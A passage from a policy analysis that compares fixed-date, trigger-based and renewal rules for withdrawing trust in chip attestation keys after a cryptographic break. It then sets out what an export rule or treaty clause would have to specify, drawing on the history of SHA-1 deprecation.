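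| Sum of the four | 6 exposed, 8 needless | 8 exposed, 0 needless | 4 exposed, 8 needless |

Whatever dates are chosen, C never leaves the regime exposed for longer than A does. It also never adds needless distrust, because it ends trust before 2031 only after a real break. A regime with a fixed date should therefore add a trigger, unless it expects false alarms. Under C, a false alarm in January 2028 would lead the regime to distrust sound attestations two years earlier than under A, until it reinstated them.

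The trigger makes C differ from A only if the demonstration comes before January 2030, which happens in only one scenario. If the trigger mentioned only quantum computers, the 2027 break would never activate it, and the regime would be exposed for nine years under B and four under C.

The choice between B and C is closer. As a guess, the scenarios have chances of 20%, 15%, 60% and 5%, in the order of the table. Compared with B, C then avoids an average of 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65 years of exposure but adds 0.20 × 3 + 0.60 × 5 = 3.6 years of needless distrust. C is the better rule if a year of exposure is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as a year of needless distrust. That ratio is hard to meet for a regime with few inspectors, although the calculation counts every year equally and needless distrust does less harm as old chips retire.

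Moving the date in A and C to 2033 would remove two years of needless distrust in each scenario where those rules cause any, and add two years of exposure to the secret break. The non-quantum break would leave A exposed for six years, while C's exposure would stay at two. The ratio at which C overtakes B would hardly change, at about 5.7, because it depends much more on how likely a secret break is. If that chance were 30% and the chance of no break 45%, C would overtake B at a ratio of only about 2.6.

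The one-year wait in B and C adds a year of exposure when the demonstration decides the date. A regime whose chips already had tested post-quantum keys could shorten the wait to a few weeks.

A renewal rule with a first lapse in 2031 could do better than all three in the scenario with a public break. If the parties renewed every year and refused to renew on the day of the break, there would be no exposure and no needless distrust. In the scenario with a secret break, they would keep renewing until 2033 and be exposed for four years. They would also need a separate trigger to respond to the 2027 break before the first lapse.

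### What a clause would have to specify

An export rule or treaty that used rule C would have to specify which attestations it covers. It should name each curve separately, so that it can drop P-256 without dropping P-384. It should also cover any attestation with a vulnerable key anywhere in its certificate chain, unless the device key is in the register. NIST let agencies keep verifying old SHA-1 signatures after it forbade new ones, but a quantum forger could backdate an attestation, so the rule or treaty should accept old attestations only with independent proof of when they were made.

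The latest date should be a named day, preferably not 1 January. Microsoft moved its SHA-1 deadline from January to February because companies freeze their systems over the holidays. Cloutier (2016) reports in *Microsoft Adjusts the SHA-1 Deprecation Date* that Microsoft's partners had said a January date was "effectively a November date". By the same reasoning, a deadline of 1 January 2031 gives operators until about November 2030.

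The clause must count any attack that takes fewer than a specified number of steps as a break, whatever method it uses. It must also name who decides and by when. To avoid Mozilla's mistake, the trigger could take effect 60 days after a party solves a freshly generated problem, unless the deciding body finds the test faulty. The old attestations would then lapse even if the body did nothing. Weaker evidence, such as an intelligence report, could move the regime to the stage where attestations need corroboration.

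The notice period should be as long as the regime needs to put its substitute in place. The clause should define that substitute by specifying the inspectors, the number of visits, and the chips that must already carry a second key. It should also specify how to restore trust after a false alarm.

Some operators will miss the deadline, so the clause should limit exceptions in advance. Worldpay's request was easier to judge because it concerned only nine certificates. An exception for chips could likewise list the covered chips by serial number, require regular inspections at the operator's expense and end on a fixed date.

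An export regulator can change its own rule, so buyers can rely on the clause only if it appears in each licence from the start. In a treaty, the main question is who can move the date. Any party that proves a break should be able to bring the date forward, but extending it should require every party's consent.
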